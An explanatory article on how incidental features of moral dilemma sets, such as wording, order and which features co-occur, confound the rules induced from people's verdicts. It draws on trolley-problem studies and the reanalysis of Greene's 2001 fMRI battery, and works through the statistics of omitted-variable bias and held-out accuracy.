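# Surface confounds in moral vignette sets and the principles induced from them

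## What is a surface confound in a set of moral cases?

A surface confound in a set of moral cases is an incidental feature, such as wording, physical detail or place in the questionnaire, that varies together with a morally important one. Philosophers and psychologists often study moral judgment by inventing short cases, asking people whether some act in each is permissible, and looking for a general rule that would account for the answers. Developers of AI systems now do much the same with larger sets of cases, and leave part of the generalising to statistical models or language models. Two cases that differ in a morally important respect usually differ in incidental respects too, so a rule based on an incidental difference can still describe the answers well.

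Each moral case is a vignette, a short written or drawn story that people judge. A battery is a fixed set of vignettes that a study uses together, and a verdict is one judgment on one vignette, such as "permissible" or "save the left group". Principle induction means deriving general rules from verdicts by hand, with statistics or with a language model.

### The switch and the footbridge

The most familiar vignettes come from the trolley problem, which Judith Jarvis Thomson developed in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) from a case by Philippa Foot. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. You are standing beside a lever. If you push it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one worker there instead. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is again heading for five workers, but there is no lever. You are on a bridge over the track next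 to a very large man, who is heavy enough to stop the trolley, though you are not. If you push him off the bridge, he will die and the five will live.

Both acts trade one life for five, but people judge them very differently. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) presented versions of the two cases to visitors to a website and analysed only the first case each visitor judged. Among those who read about Denise, who can turn the train, 89% called her act permissible, compared with 11% among those who read about Frank, who can shove a heavy man in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) asked 70,000 people what a man should do in each case. On average across countries, 81% wanted him to flip the switch and 51% wanted him to push. The gap was 30 points rather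 than 78, perhaps because the question was different or because the volunteers were mostly young men, but in every country more people favoured flipping the switch than pushing.

The gap is harder to explain than to find, because the two stories differ in many ways. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) presents the two cases in closely parallel sentences, but many differences remain.

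| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| What you do | Push a lever | Push a man |
| What you act on | The trolley | The victim |
| Role of the one death | A side effect: the five would live even if the side track were empty | A means: the five live only because his body stops the trolley |
| Source of the danger to the one | A threat that already exists, now turned his way | Arguably a new threat |
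| Your distance from him | Some way off | Right beside him |
| Who he is | A worker on the tracks | A very large man on a bridge |
| What happens to him | The trolley hits him | He falls, then the trolley hits him |
| How believable the plan is | Levers do divert trolleys | A human body has to stop one |
| Could you die in his place? | The story never raises it | The story rules it out: you are too light |

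Several of these rows have had defenders. Hauser and colleagues suggested that their result might depend on the role of the death, physical contact, or whether the threat was new or redirected. Thomson considered whether track workers accept the risk of being hit when they take the job, but rejected the idea because turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the people on the tracks were young children. Believability may matter too. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) told participants to suspend disbelief, then asked how they thought the plan would really turn out. Those who expected it to go worse than described gave the act lower ratings, although they may have been justifying a rating they had already given.

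People who analyse the cases disagree even about which rows belong in the table. Hauser and colleagues wrote that Frank, who pushes the man, introduces a new threat. On Thomson's account, the person who pushes the man does exactly what the person at the switch does, which is to make a trolley that threatens five people threaten one instead.

If the pair is the only evidence, the size of the gap is the only number available for working out which of the nine differences produced it. Any one of them, or any combination, could have done so, which leaves 511 possible explanations. Asking another 70,000 people would measure the gap more precisely but would not rule out any of these explanations.

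More cases do help, as Greene and colleagues showed with four versions of the footbridge story. Joe could push the man with his hands, push him with a pole, or drop him through a trap door using a switch either on the bridge or some distance away. Hands and pole drew similar ratings, as did the near and far switches, so neither touching the victim nor standing close to him seemed to matter. The pole and the near switch drew different ratings, and only the pole involves what the study calls personal force, in which the force on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had earlier reported an effect of physical contact, which on this reading was an effect of personal force.

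Personal force also explains only part of the difference in verdicts. In another vignette, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch in time, and he knocks a man to his death on the way. This involves as much bodily force as a shove, but the death is a side effect, and participants found it about as acceptable as turning the trolley. Feltz and May (2017), in *The means/side-effect distinction in moral cognition*, pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants and likewise found that the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect depends mainly on personal contact. McHugh and colleagues, whose journal reviewed their plan before they collected the data, found that both factors influence verdicts. The best current answer therefore combines two rows of the table, which nobody could have inferred from the original pair of cases.

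### Considerations, surface features and confounds

A moral consideration is a feature of a case that counts for or against an act, such as the number of deaths. A surface feature is a feature of how a case is presented that is not supposed to affect what is right, such as the passenger being named Denise in the trolley pair, or "push him" coming first in the list of answers. A confound is a feature that varies with the one under study, so a researcher can mistake its effect for that of the feature under study.

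A confound need not be a surface feature. In the footbridge case, pushing is a confound for anyone testing whether it matters that a death is a means, even if pushing people is a legitimate thing to object to. The problem is worse when nobody would defend the confounding feature as a moral reason. Personal force is a borderline case. Greene and colleagues doubted that philosophers who defend the moral weight of intention would be glad to find it tied to the use of muscle, but the two were linked in people's verdicts.

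Cushman and colleagues call any single factor a "principle" if it "consistently produces divergent moral judgments" when a researcher varies it, and they assume nothing about the psychology behind it. By that standard, a turn of phrase could be a principle if it reliably changed verdicts.

Vignettes also make surface features hard to ignore. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), an assessment of moral competence in language models, describes how a writer turns a situation into a vignette. The writer leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and usually ends on a forced choice, a question that offers two options and no way to decline. Readers reasonably assume that the remaining details matter. The large man is large only because the plot needs a heavy body, but his size is one of the few facts the writer chose to include, so readers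 are likely to think it matters.

### Where confounds come from

Wording is one source of surface confounds. The switch and footbridge cases differ in too many ways, so Hauser and colleagues wrote a more closely matched pair. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side track looping back toward the five. In Ned's case, a man on the loop stops the train with his body. In Oscar's case, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. Neither story involves pushing, and the number of deaths is the same. Ned's act was judged permissible by 56% of participants and Oscar's by 72%. They concluded that people apply the principle of double effect, which is more lenient toward harm as a side effect than toward harm as a means.

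Following a suggestion by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich, Greene and colleagues attributed the 16-point gap to a phrase in Ned's vignette, which introduces the man on the track as a "heavy object". Oscar's vignette does not describe him that way. When they tested their own versions of the two cases, they found no significant difference. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because they had 226 people in the two conditions, against more than 2,600 in the earlier study. When they reanalysed an older battery, the means/side-effect difference also appeared without personal force, though more weakly. If the phrase was responsible, the gap was a framing effect, a change in verdict caused by describing the same facts differently.

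The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is a surface change. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a vignette in which someone cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and a second version that replaces "shame" with "shave". This one-letter edit changes the act from an insult to a service. In another item, a person pays off debts before buying things for themselves, which people rated at 2.56 on average. When the purchase was changed to food for their children, the rating fell to −0.32. That drop is not a framing effect, because the edit changed the facts of the case.

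Confounds can also come from order effects, which are changes in verdict caused by the cases that came before. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites an old finding that a bad deed often seems less severe after a worse one. If every participant reads the switch case first and the footbridge case second, position varies perfectly with content, and position may explain part of the gap between their verdicts. Hauser and colleagues avoided this by showing the cases in random order and comparing only first answers. The order of the two options within a question can matter too, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presented each pair of situations to its models in both orders. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), however, people judged 25 scenarios either before or after answering detailed questions about them, and the researchers detected no difference for any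 scenario.

Wording and order bias a comparison only when they correlate with another difference between the cases. If the phrase "heavy object" appeared in a random half of Ned's vignettes and a random half of Oscar's, it would add noise to the verdicts on both without biasing the comparison between them.

The third source is the composition of the battery, or which features occur together across the whole set. This problem can remain even when every sentence is worded fairly and the order of cases is random. The switch and footbridge cases are the smallest example, and longer batteries have the same problem whenever their writers model new stories on those two. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Joshua Greene recalled sorting dilemmas into footbridge-like and switch-like groups for a brain-imaging study: "We did not know which features were the relevant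 ones". This kind of confound can also exaggerate a real effect. Earlier studies disagreed on whether people weigh intent differently in different moral domains. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) tested this with carefully controlled vignettes and found that the difference remained but was small.

### From verdicts to rules

Researchers derive rules from moral verdicts in three ways. They can generalise by hand, as Thomson did in proposing that one may turn an existing danger from five people onto one, so long as the means of turning it do not themselves violate that person's rights. They can fit a preference model, a statistical model that predicts which of two options people choose, to data such as visitors' choices on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Or they can use a language model to generate written principles from the verdicts,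 as in Inverse Constitutional AI, a method for recovering rules from recorded preferences. Language models sometimes also help create the cases. For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), GPT-4 picked out the central morally relevant action in each scenario and helped write the variants that people then judged, so one model's selection of what was morally relevant shaped the cases before anyone gave a verdict.

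All three routes draw their evidence from the battery. If pushing someone and using someone's death as a means always occur together in it, neither a philosopher nor a model can use it to tell which feature matters, because a rule against either one gives the same verdict on every case. The two rules can give different verdicts on new cases. A rule against pushing allows Joe to open the trap door, but a rule against using a death as a means forbids it. Thomson discusses a case of Foot's in which a hospital can save five patients only by manufacturing a gas, and the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. Both rules allow the hospital to make the gas, since nobody pushes the sixth patient and the death is a side effect, but Thomson thought it plainly wrong. The more refined rule about personal force has its own failures. Greene (2016) points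 out in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that people recoil from firing even a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is much more like flipping a switch than shoving.

The same choice of rule also matters outside the laboratory. In many countries a doctor may give a dying patient pain relief that will foreseeably shorten the patient's life, but may not kill the patient to end the pain, even at the patient's request. A rule about means and side effects distinguishes these two acts, but a rule about pushing does not.

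## Why can a rule fit the verdicts and still name the wrong feature?

Two rules can fit a set of verdicts almost equally well even when they disagree about some of the cases. How often they disagree depends on which features happen to appear together in the battery, and we can find out by counting the cases. The battery that Adam Moore, Brian Clark and Michael Kane published in 2008 is a good one to count because they made it more carefully than most.

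### Counting the cases

*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a battery of 24 scenarios, in each of which sacrificing one person would save several others. Every scenario has a personal version, in which you harm the victim fairly directly, and an impersonal version, in which a switch or something similar comes between you and the victim. The two versions differ in length by no more than two words. In half of the dilemmas your own life is at stake too, and in half the victim will die whatever you do. Both features are equally common among personal and impersonal dilemmas, so neither can be mistaken for the personal/impersonal difference. Each participant judges one version of every scenario, twelve personal and twelve impersonal.

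The list of balanced features does not include whether the death is a means or a side effect. Psychologists who later revised the battery reported that the death was a means in all the personal dilemmas, while the impersonal ones split six and six. Six and six make twelve, the number of impersonal dilemmas that one participant saw, so the counts for one participant should be these:

| | Death is a means | Death is a side effect | Total |
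|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Impersonal | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 6 | 24 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no features comes straight from such a table. Multiply the two diagonals, subtract one product from the other, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

(12 × 6 − 0 × 6) / √(12 × 12 × 18 × 6) = 72 / 124.7 ≈ 0.58

A correlation of 0 would mean that knowing one feature doesn't help you predict the other, and 1 would mean that they always occur together. At 0.58 a researcher can still separate them, but less precisely. To find the effect of "personal" with the role of the death held fixed, the researcher has to compare the twelve personal dilemmas with the six impersonal ones in which the death is also a means. The variance of that comparison is proportional to 1/12 + 1/6, or 1/4. If the features were uncorrelated, all 24 dilemmas could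 contribute, twelve against twelve, and the variance would be proportional to 1/12 + 1/12, or 1/6. The ratio of the two variances, 1.5, is called the variance inflation factor and is usually computed as 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Adding 50% more dilemmas would restore the lost precision. Textbook rules of thumb treat the factor as a problem only when it reaches 5 or 10, so a routine check would pass this battery.

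The zero in the table is a bigger problem than the correlation. Suppose that 70% of people approve in both kinds of impersonal dilemma and 40% approve in the personal ones. All 24 dilemmas then fit the rule that bodily force makes killing worse, but they also fit the rule that it does so only when the death is a means. The first rule predicts 40% approval for the kind of dilemma that the battery lacks, a personal killing as a side effect, and the second predicts 70%. A regression with a separate column for each feature will fit the data perfectly and attribute a 30-point drop to "personal" and none to "means", whichever rule people follow, because it assumes that the effects add up. Greene and colleagues' story of Joe, who knocks a man off a footbridge while running for the switch, is an example of the missing kind, and people's tolerance of it favours the second rule.

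Whether the cell for personal killing as a side effect is really empty depends on how one reads the stories. In the personal version of one dilemma from Moore and colleagues, you are in a damaged submarine and running out of air. You can shove open a hatch to let oxygen in, but it will crush an unconscious crewmate lying under it. You would get the air even if nobody were lying there, so the death looks like a side effect. Moving this story into the empty cell lowers the correlation to 0.46 and the variance inflation to about 1.3. But the battery's only evidence on this combination would then come from one story, and any peculiarity of that story would count as an effect of the combination.

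### What a missing column does

The regression in that example had a column for each feature, but more often nobody has thought to record one of them. Suppose that 70% of people approve when the death is a side effect and 40% when it is a means, and that bodily force makes no difference. A researcher labels the dilemmas only as "personal" or "impersonal". In the personal dilemmas the death is always a means, so approval is 40%. The impersonal dilemmas are split evenly between means and side effects, so approval averages 55%. The researcher will report that personal harm lowers approval by 15 points, although its real effect is zero.

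The general formula is short:

reported slope = own effect + other effect × association

The association is how much more common the missing feature is among cases with the recorded feature than among cases without it. Here it is 100% minus 50%, or 0.5, so the reported slope is 0 + (−30 × 0.5) = −15. Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. Ding (2024), in the statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, ranks the formula among the most insightful in the subject. Its short proof is pure algebra, so it holds however people arrived at their verdicts. The bias disappears only if the missing feature has no effect or is equally common in both groups.

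The error also occurs in the other direction, but its size differs. If only bodily force mattered but the researcher had recorded only the role of the death, the association would be 12/18 minus 0/6, or two thirds. The researcher would then attribute 20 of the 30 points to "means."

The formula also gives a way to question a real result. Moore and colleagues gave the battery to students in the United States and Hong Kong. Averaged over their conditions, the American students approved of the killing in 55% of their verdicts on personal dilemmas and 65% on impersonal ones. In Hong Kong the figures were about 44% and 56%. The analysis did not include whether the death was a means or a side effect. With an association of 0.5, harm as a means would have to lower approval by 20 to 25 points to produce these gaps on its own. The disputed 16-point difference between Ned and Oscar, taken at face value,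 would produce a gap of 8 points. So the role of the death could account for a good part of the gap, and the published averages cannot rule out that it accounts for all of it. Comparing only the dilemmas in which the death is a means would help settle this.

Recording more features of the vignettes helps only with features that somebody has noticed. In the personal version of another dilemma, you throw a heavy child out of a rowboat to rescue two others. In the impersonal version, you row away from a third child whom the boat cannot hold. The two versions have the same length and number of survivors, but you kill a child in the first and leave one to die in the second. A column marked "personal" therefore also marks the difference between killing and letting die.

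### The same verdict for different reasons

*Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that a yes-or-no verdict tells us very little unless we know the reason behind it, and that researchers therefore have to choose dilemmas that people will answer for broadly the same reasons. Otherwise a single percentage can combine verdicts that people reached in quite different ways.

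In two of the three experiments in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020) crossed harm as a means with personal force, so that all four combinations occurred. They also paired each ordinary dilemma with one in which the harm does no good overall. In one pair, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving, which would hit an old lady in the ordinary version and a group of children in the other. Someone who cares about outcomes accepts the first swerve and rejects the second, while someone who refuses to do harm rejects both.

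A person's tendency to maximise good outcomes, U, is the share of pointless harms they reject minus the share of ordinary harms they reject. Their tendency to reject harm as such, D, is the share of ordinary harms they reject divided by 1 − U. If two participants both reject half of the ordinary harms, but one rejects 90% of the pointless harms and the other 60%, the first has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83, and the second has U = 0.1 and D = 0.56. Most batteries contain only ordinary dilemmas, on which these two participants would look identical because both approve half the time.

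Ludwig and colleagues found that harm as a means and personal force each raised D and lowered U, and that the plain approval rate did not show these separate influences. D and U provide more information about people's reasons than the approval rate does, but they don't identify those reasons. The method depends on a model of how the two tendencies combine, and Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that D may reflect either an aversion to harmful acts or a principle that people consciously apply.

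### Five cases in a hundred

Rival rules usually disagree about at least a few cases in a large battery, and only these discordant cases provide evidence about which rule is right. Suppose there are 100 vignettes with one verdict on each, and two rules disagree about five of them. Suppose also that people's verdicts follow one of the rules, the true one, 90% of the time, and otherwise depart from it through inattention or because of something the rule leaves out. The true rule will then predict 90 verdicts on average. The false rule will predict 85.5 of the 95 verdicts where the two rules agree. On the other five it is right only when people depart from the true rule, which adds 0.5 and brings its score to 86%.

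If people follow the true rule only 70% of the time, which is not low for moral dilemmas, the gap in fit between the two rules shrinks further. On average, the false rule matches people's verdicts in 66.5 of the 95 cases where the rules agree and 1.5 of the five where they differ, so it fits 68% of verdicts and the true rule fits 70%.

| | Verdicts follow the true rule 90% of the time | Verdicts follow it 70% of the time |
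|---|---|---|
| Average score of the true rule | 90% | 70% |
| Average score of the false rule | 86% | 68% |
| Chance that the true rule scores higher | 99% | 84% |
| Chance that it wins all five discordant cases | 59% | 17% |

The true rule scores higher whenever it wins at least three of the five discordant cases, which is how the third row is calculated. At 70%, a researcher who keeps the better-scoring of the two rules will keep the wrong one about one time in six. With ten rival rules, each disagreeing with the true rule about a different five cases, the chance that the true rule beats them all is 0.84^10, or about 17%.

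Even if all five discordant verdicts favoured the same rule, the result would not be statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold. If people favoured neither rule on the discordant cases, five verdicts would all agree, in either direction, with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Six unanimous verdicts would pass, at 0.031, but if people follow a rule 70% of the time, six verdicts will be unanimous only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of passing at that rate, a researcher would need about 50 discordant cases. If five in every hundred vignettes are discordant, that takes 1,000 vignettes, unless the researcher deliberately writes discordant ones.

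Recruiting more people is useful, but it does not replace adding vignettes. If 1,000 people judge the same five discordant vignettes, the verdicts on those five become very precise, though they may not carry over to a sixth, because each vignette has its own plot and phrasing. If a cell is empty, as in the table of 24 dilemmas, adding participants does not fill it.

Moore and colleagues made several sensible checks of this kind. They treated each dilemma, rather than each person, as the unit of analysis and still found less approval for personal killing (p = 0.02). The result also held when they left out any one scenario, and they found the same pattern in Hong Kong with a Chinese translation. This is good evidence that the gap does not come from one odd story or one group of students. But these checks are little help in explaining why the gap exists, because "personal" and "means" are associated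 across the whole battery, and the association remains when a scenario is removed or the language changes.

### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is how often a rule or model correctly predicts verdicts that were not used to build it. It is the standard check for overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its own data. Researchers typically shuffle the cases, fit the model to most of them and test it on the rest. But shuffling gives the test cases roughly the same mix of features as the others, and so the same correlations. If discordant cases make up 5% of the battery, they will make up about 5% of the test set, and the false rule will score about 86% there too. Any combination of features missing from the battery will also be missing from every test set drawn from it.

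The researcher who recorded only "personal" and "impersonal" would have a model that predicts 40% approval for personal dilemmas and 55% for impersonal ones. Both predictions are right on average for held-out dilemmas from the same battery. In a new battery where every death is a side effect, approval would be 70% for every dilemma, so the model would be 30 points too low on the personal dilemmas and 15 too low on the impersonal ones.

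Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that the problem also arises in data unrelated to morality. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials by 81 features, many of them slightly different summaries of the same physical property. A linear regression gives every feature a weight. For the weights to be read as a list of what matters, Sharma and colleagues require that they stay much the same from one sample of the data to another and that similar features get similar weights. Strong correlations between features undermine both conditions. Near-duplicate features can receive large weights of opposite sign, even when the model predicts new data well and does not overfit.

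The usual treatment for unstable weights is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Sharma and colleagues find that it makes them more stable, but that the pattern of weights can still change considerably with the strength of the penalty while the quality of the predictions barely changes. Suppose that bodily force and harm as a means always occurred together in a moral battery and jointly lowered approval by 30 points. Weights of 30 and 0 would predict every verdict as well as 0 and 30, or 50 and −20. The penalty depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 900 for each of the first two pairs, 2,900 for the third, and 450 for 15 and 15. The penalty alone therefore determines the split, and ridge regression favours equal weights whichever feature people were responding to.

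The false rule may be good enough for someone who only wants to forecast verdicts on new dilemmas, as long as those resemble the old ones. Such a user loses two or four points of accuracy and may find the rule simpler. But when the battery's cases are invented, there is little reason to expect other cases to resemble them. Discordant cases are rare in a battery because its writers wrote few of them, so their rarity there doesn't show how often they occur elsewhere. If half the cases are discordant and people still follow the true rule 90% of the time, the rule that scored 86% on the battery will score 50%.

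## Which features travel together in hand-written sets of dilemmas?

Whoever writes a set of dilemmas decides which features occur together in it, usually without meaning to. The best-documented example is a set of 60 short stories that Joshua Greene and four colleagues wrote for a brain-imaging study, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). They proposed that people refuse to push a man off a footbridge because the thought of pushing him causes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch. Other psychologists used the stories for years, and one of the main results turned out to come from the choice of stories.

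### Sixty dilemmas for a scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow. The signal from a single story is too noisy to interpret, so researchers average over many stories of the same kind. Greene's team therefore needed one set of dilemmas like the footbridge case and another like the switch case. They had to decide what the stories in each set should have in common, and Greene recalled in 2009 that they "hazarded a guess".

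Under the team's guess, a dilemma was "personal" if the proposed act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and it would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Every other moral dilemma was "impersonal". The deflection condition follows Thomson and reflects the idea that a person who only redirects a threat has "edited" the harm and not "authored" it. Two people coded the dilemmas independently. The team called the distinction a "first cut" and expected to revise it.

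The personal set included the footbridge, a case of stealing one person's organs to give to five others, and a case of throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included the switch, but also a case of keeping the money in a lost wallet. Because a personal dilemma had to involve serious bodily harm, minor wrongs could only be impersonal. The two sets therefore differed in severity as well as in pushing versus switching. Moore and colleagues later pointed out that the personal stories were also longer and more complex.

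Nine students took part in each of two experiments. They read the dilemmas in random order in the scanner and pressed a button to judge each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during personal dilemmas than during impersonal dilemmas or non-moral questions, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

The team also predicted that people would take longer to approve of personal harm than to reject it. If such harm triggers a quick emotional response against it, anyone who approves has to overcome that response. In the Stroop task, people are similarly slow to name the green ink of the printed word "red", because reading the word interferes with the answer. The second experiment seemed to confirm the prediction. In personal dilemmas, "appropriate" answers were slower than "inappropriate" ones (p < 0.0005), and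 there was no significant difference in the other two sets. But the test treated the nine participants, and not the dilemmas, as a sample, so it could not show that the result would hold for other dilemmas.

The researchers checked for one confound. Approving of the push is also the minority answer, and people may be slow to give unpopular answers. For the second experiment, they therefore added personal dilemmas in which most people approve, such as one where enemy soldiers will find and kill you, your baby and several others unless you smother the baby to stop it crying. Approvals in these cases took longer than the majority answer of "inappropriate" did in other dilemmas, so unpopularity could not fully explain the slow approvals.

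### The annoying architect

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the same reaction times dilemma by dilemma (an item analysis). When they excluded the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved the action, the gap between slow approvals and fast refusals disappeared.

The removed stories contained no real conflict. *Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) gives the example of a "personal" dilemma that asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, has no more reason to allow this than anyone else. Participants quickly said no.

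Suppose one person judges 20 personal dilemmas. Twelve are real conflicts, in which the person approves six times and refuses six times, always after 6 seconds. The other eight resemble the architect case, and the person refuses each after 3.5 seconds. The approvals then average 6 seconds, and the 14 refusals average (6 × 6 + 8 × 3.5) / 14, or about 4.6 seconds. Approving looks 1.4 seconds slower, although both answers took the same time in every real conflict. This is omitted-variable bias again. The omitted variable is whether the story offers any good reason for the harm, and stories without one supply 8 of the 14 refusals and none of the approvals.

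The earlier check on unpopular answers could not have detected this. Refusing to murder the architect is also the majority answer, so fast refusals to do so were in the comparison group for the crying-baby approvals.

Once the weak stories were removed, people took longer to answer personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave. The personal stories were also longer, so the slower answers may not count against the idea of a quick emotional reaction to personal harm. When Moore, Clark and Kane matched the length and complexity of the personal and impersonal versions in their own set of dilemmas, people answered the personal ones faster. Which kind people answered faster seems to have depended on how the stories were written.

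Greene agreed that the original effect was an artifact, praised the reanalysis, and added that the psychologist Liane Young had already found the same problem in his data. But six years later, Kahane complained that fairly recent studies still used the original battery and counted approval of the architect's murder as a utilitarian judgment, though he noted that other researchers had moved to better-controlled sets.

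### What the correction left standing

Greene's wider dual-process theory holds that automatic emotional responses drive most refusals to sacrifice one person for several, and that slower, controlled reasoning drives most approvals. He defended it by separating it from the personal/impersonal distinction. The theory is about the kind of processing behind a verdict, while the distinction is about which feature of a story sets off the emotional response, so either could be right even if the other were wrong.

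Greene's most direct evidence came from an experiment that he and colleagues published in 2008. It used only high-conflict dilemmas, in which the harm has a clear benefit and people disagree about whether to inflict it. Some participants judged the dilemmas under cognitive load, while doing a second task. The load slowed approvals but had no significant effect on the speed of refusals, and the pattern also held when the researchers analysed the data by dilemma. The experiment did not compare personal with impersonal dilemmas, so the fault in the old battery cannot have produced the result. Greene also cited patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, who made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as the comparison group.

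It was still unclear why approvals were not slower in the reanalysed data. In the 2008 experiment, when people had no second task, those who approved often were quicker to approve than to refuse, and those who approved rarely were quicker to refuse. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, which draws on five datasets, offers a simple account of this. A Rasch model places people and dilemmas on one scale, according to how readily each person approves and how hard each dilemma is to approve. People take longest when they are indifferent between the two answers, and they are slow to give an answer that is improbable for them. On this account, a slow approval may only mean that the person seldom approves. This does not by itself explain why a second task should slow only approvals. The evidence for the reasoning half of the theory is mixed, and Patil and colleagues (2021) call it "far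 less consistent" than the evidence that emotion supports refusals.

Moore and colleagues looked for the predicted slowness in their own, better-matched battery. Reaction times usually have a long tail of slow answers, which an average hides, so they fitted a distribution that describes the bulk of the answers and the tail separately. Personal dilemmas had a faster bulk but a longer tail than impersonal ones, and their tail was longer for approvals than for refusals. Moore and colleagues took the tail as a sign of conflict between two responses. The difference between approvals and refusals appeared again among students at Princeton but was only a trend among students in Hong Kong (p = 0.074 on a one-sided test). The p-values also come from comparing 24 resampled datasets that share nearly all their dilemmas, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The results are in the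 direction Greene predicted, but they are weak evidence on their own.

Using only high-conflict dilemmas removes the architect dilemma, but Kahane objects that this selects stories by how people answered rather than by what the stories contain. It excludes the case of killing one person to give his organs to five, because almost everyone rejects that, even though few stories divide utilitarians from their opponents more sharply. It also keeps stories that give people who are not utilitarians a reason to approve of the sacrifice. Drawing on work by Rosas and Koenigs, he points to dilemmas in which the sacrifice also saves your own life, the victim would die anyway, or the victim is the source of the danger. In the crying-baby story, your own life is at stake and the baby will die whatever you do. Moore and colleagues found that both features raise approval, so Greene's team introduced two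 confounds when they added this story to remove another.

### What separates the footbridge from the switch?

None of this shows which feature of the footbridge story people object to. By 2009 psychologists had proposed several, which Greene listed in his reply. The table compares these features across four ways of causing the one death, all taken from trolley stories in which one person dies and five are saved.

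| Proposed feature | Pushing him off the bridge | Dropping him through a trap door | Knocking him off while running to a switch | Turning the trolley onto him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by the 2001 conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Physical contact | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No mechanism between agent and victim | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Acting on the victim, not the threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
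| Death as a means | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Personal force | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Personal force and death as a means together | Yes | No | No | No |

Every proposal fits the standard pair, because every row has "yes" for pushing and "no" for diverting the trolley. The proposals differ only in the two middle columns. In experiments by Greene and colleagues, people rated the trap door as more acceptable than a push with a pole, and the collision as about as acceptable as diverting the trolley. Only the bottom row fits both results.

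The evidence for personal force as such is fairly good. Ratings of pushing with a pole and opening the trap door from beside the victim differed by 0.40 standard deviations (p = 0.006), in groups of 72 and 160 people. To check that this did not depend on trolleys, the researchers borrowed a story in which a speedboat can save five drowning people only by losing a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale where 1 means forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory, pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing with an oar 2.33, while accelerating so that the passenger tumbles off the back averaged 3.30. Ratings again varied with force but not with contact. But the driver who accelerates acts on the boat and not on the passenger, so the proposal about acting on the victim explains these ratings just as well.

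To separate force from intention, Greene and colleagues needed stories with one but not the other, and a story with both. They already had the two looping-track stories, which involve no force, and the collision on the bridge, which involves force without intention. They added a story in which Joe must deliberately push the man out of his way to reach the switch, though the man's body does not stop the trolley. This story drew lower ratings than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another.

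They then reclassified 19 dilemmas from the battery of Cushman and colleagues and averaged the ratings, on the scale from 1 to 7, for each combination:

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Death is a means | 3.58 (5 dilemmas) | 2.92 (3 dilemmas) |
| Death is a side effect | 4.25 (6 dilemmas) | 4.53 (5 dilemmas) |

Force lowered the rating by 0.66 when the death was a means. When the death was a side effect, ratings were 0.28 higher with force, but this difference was not significant. The interaction between force and whether the death was a means or a side effect was significant (p = 0.04), but the most important cell has only three dilemmas, so one unusual dilemma can change its average a lot.

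Ratings are also hard to compare across the experiments. Pushing the man aside to reach the switch scored about 5 on a nine-point scale, roughly the same as dropping him through the trap door, although only the push involved personal force. Greene and colleagues suggested that dropping someone is an extra harm, and that pushing a man aside does not use him in the way that stopping a trolley with his body does. Both suggestions are plausible, and both involve further features that differed between the stories. The researchers also conceded that it is unclear whether the harm is a means when Joe pushes the man aside, since Joe needs the push but does not need the man to be hurt. Anyone coding stories for "means" has to make judgments like this one before running any statistics.

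### Waving and beckoning

The philosopher Peter Railton asked students in his introductory ethics class about two trolley dilemmas that involve no physical force. In one, you can save five workers by waving them off the track, but a man standing nearer to you will see the wave, step onto the track and die. In the other, you can beckon to a large man, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Waving was endorsed by 87% of the students and beckoning by 42%. Most also said they would trust a roommate less if the roommate beckoned, and about as much as before if the roommate waved. Railton concluded that people judge what sort of person would do such a thing, as well as the act and its outcome.

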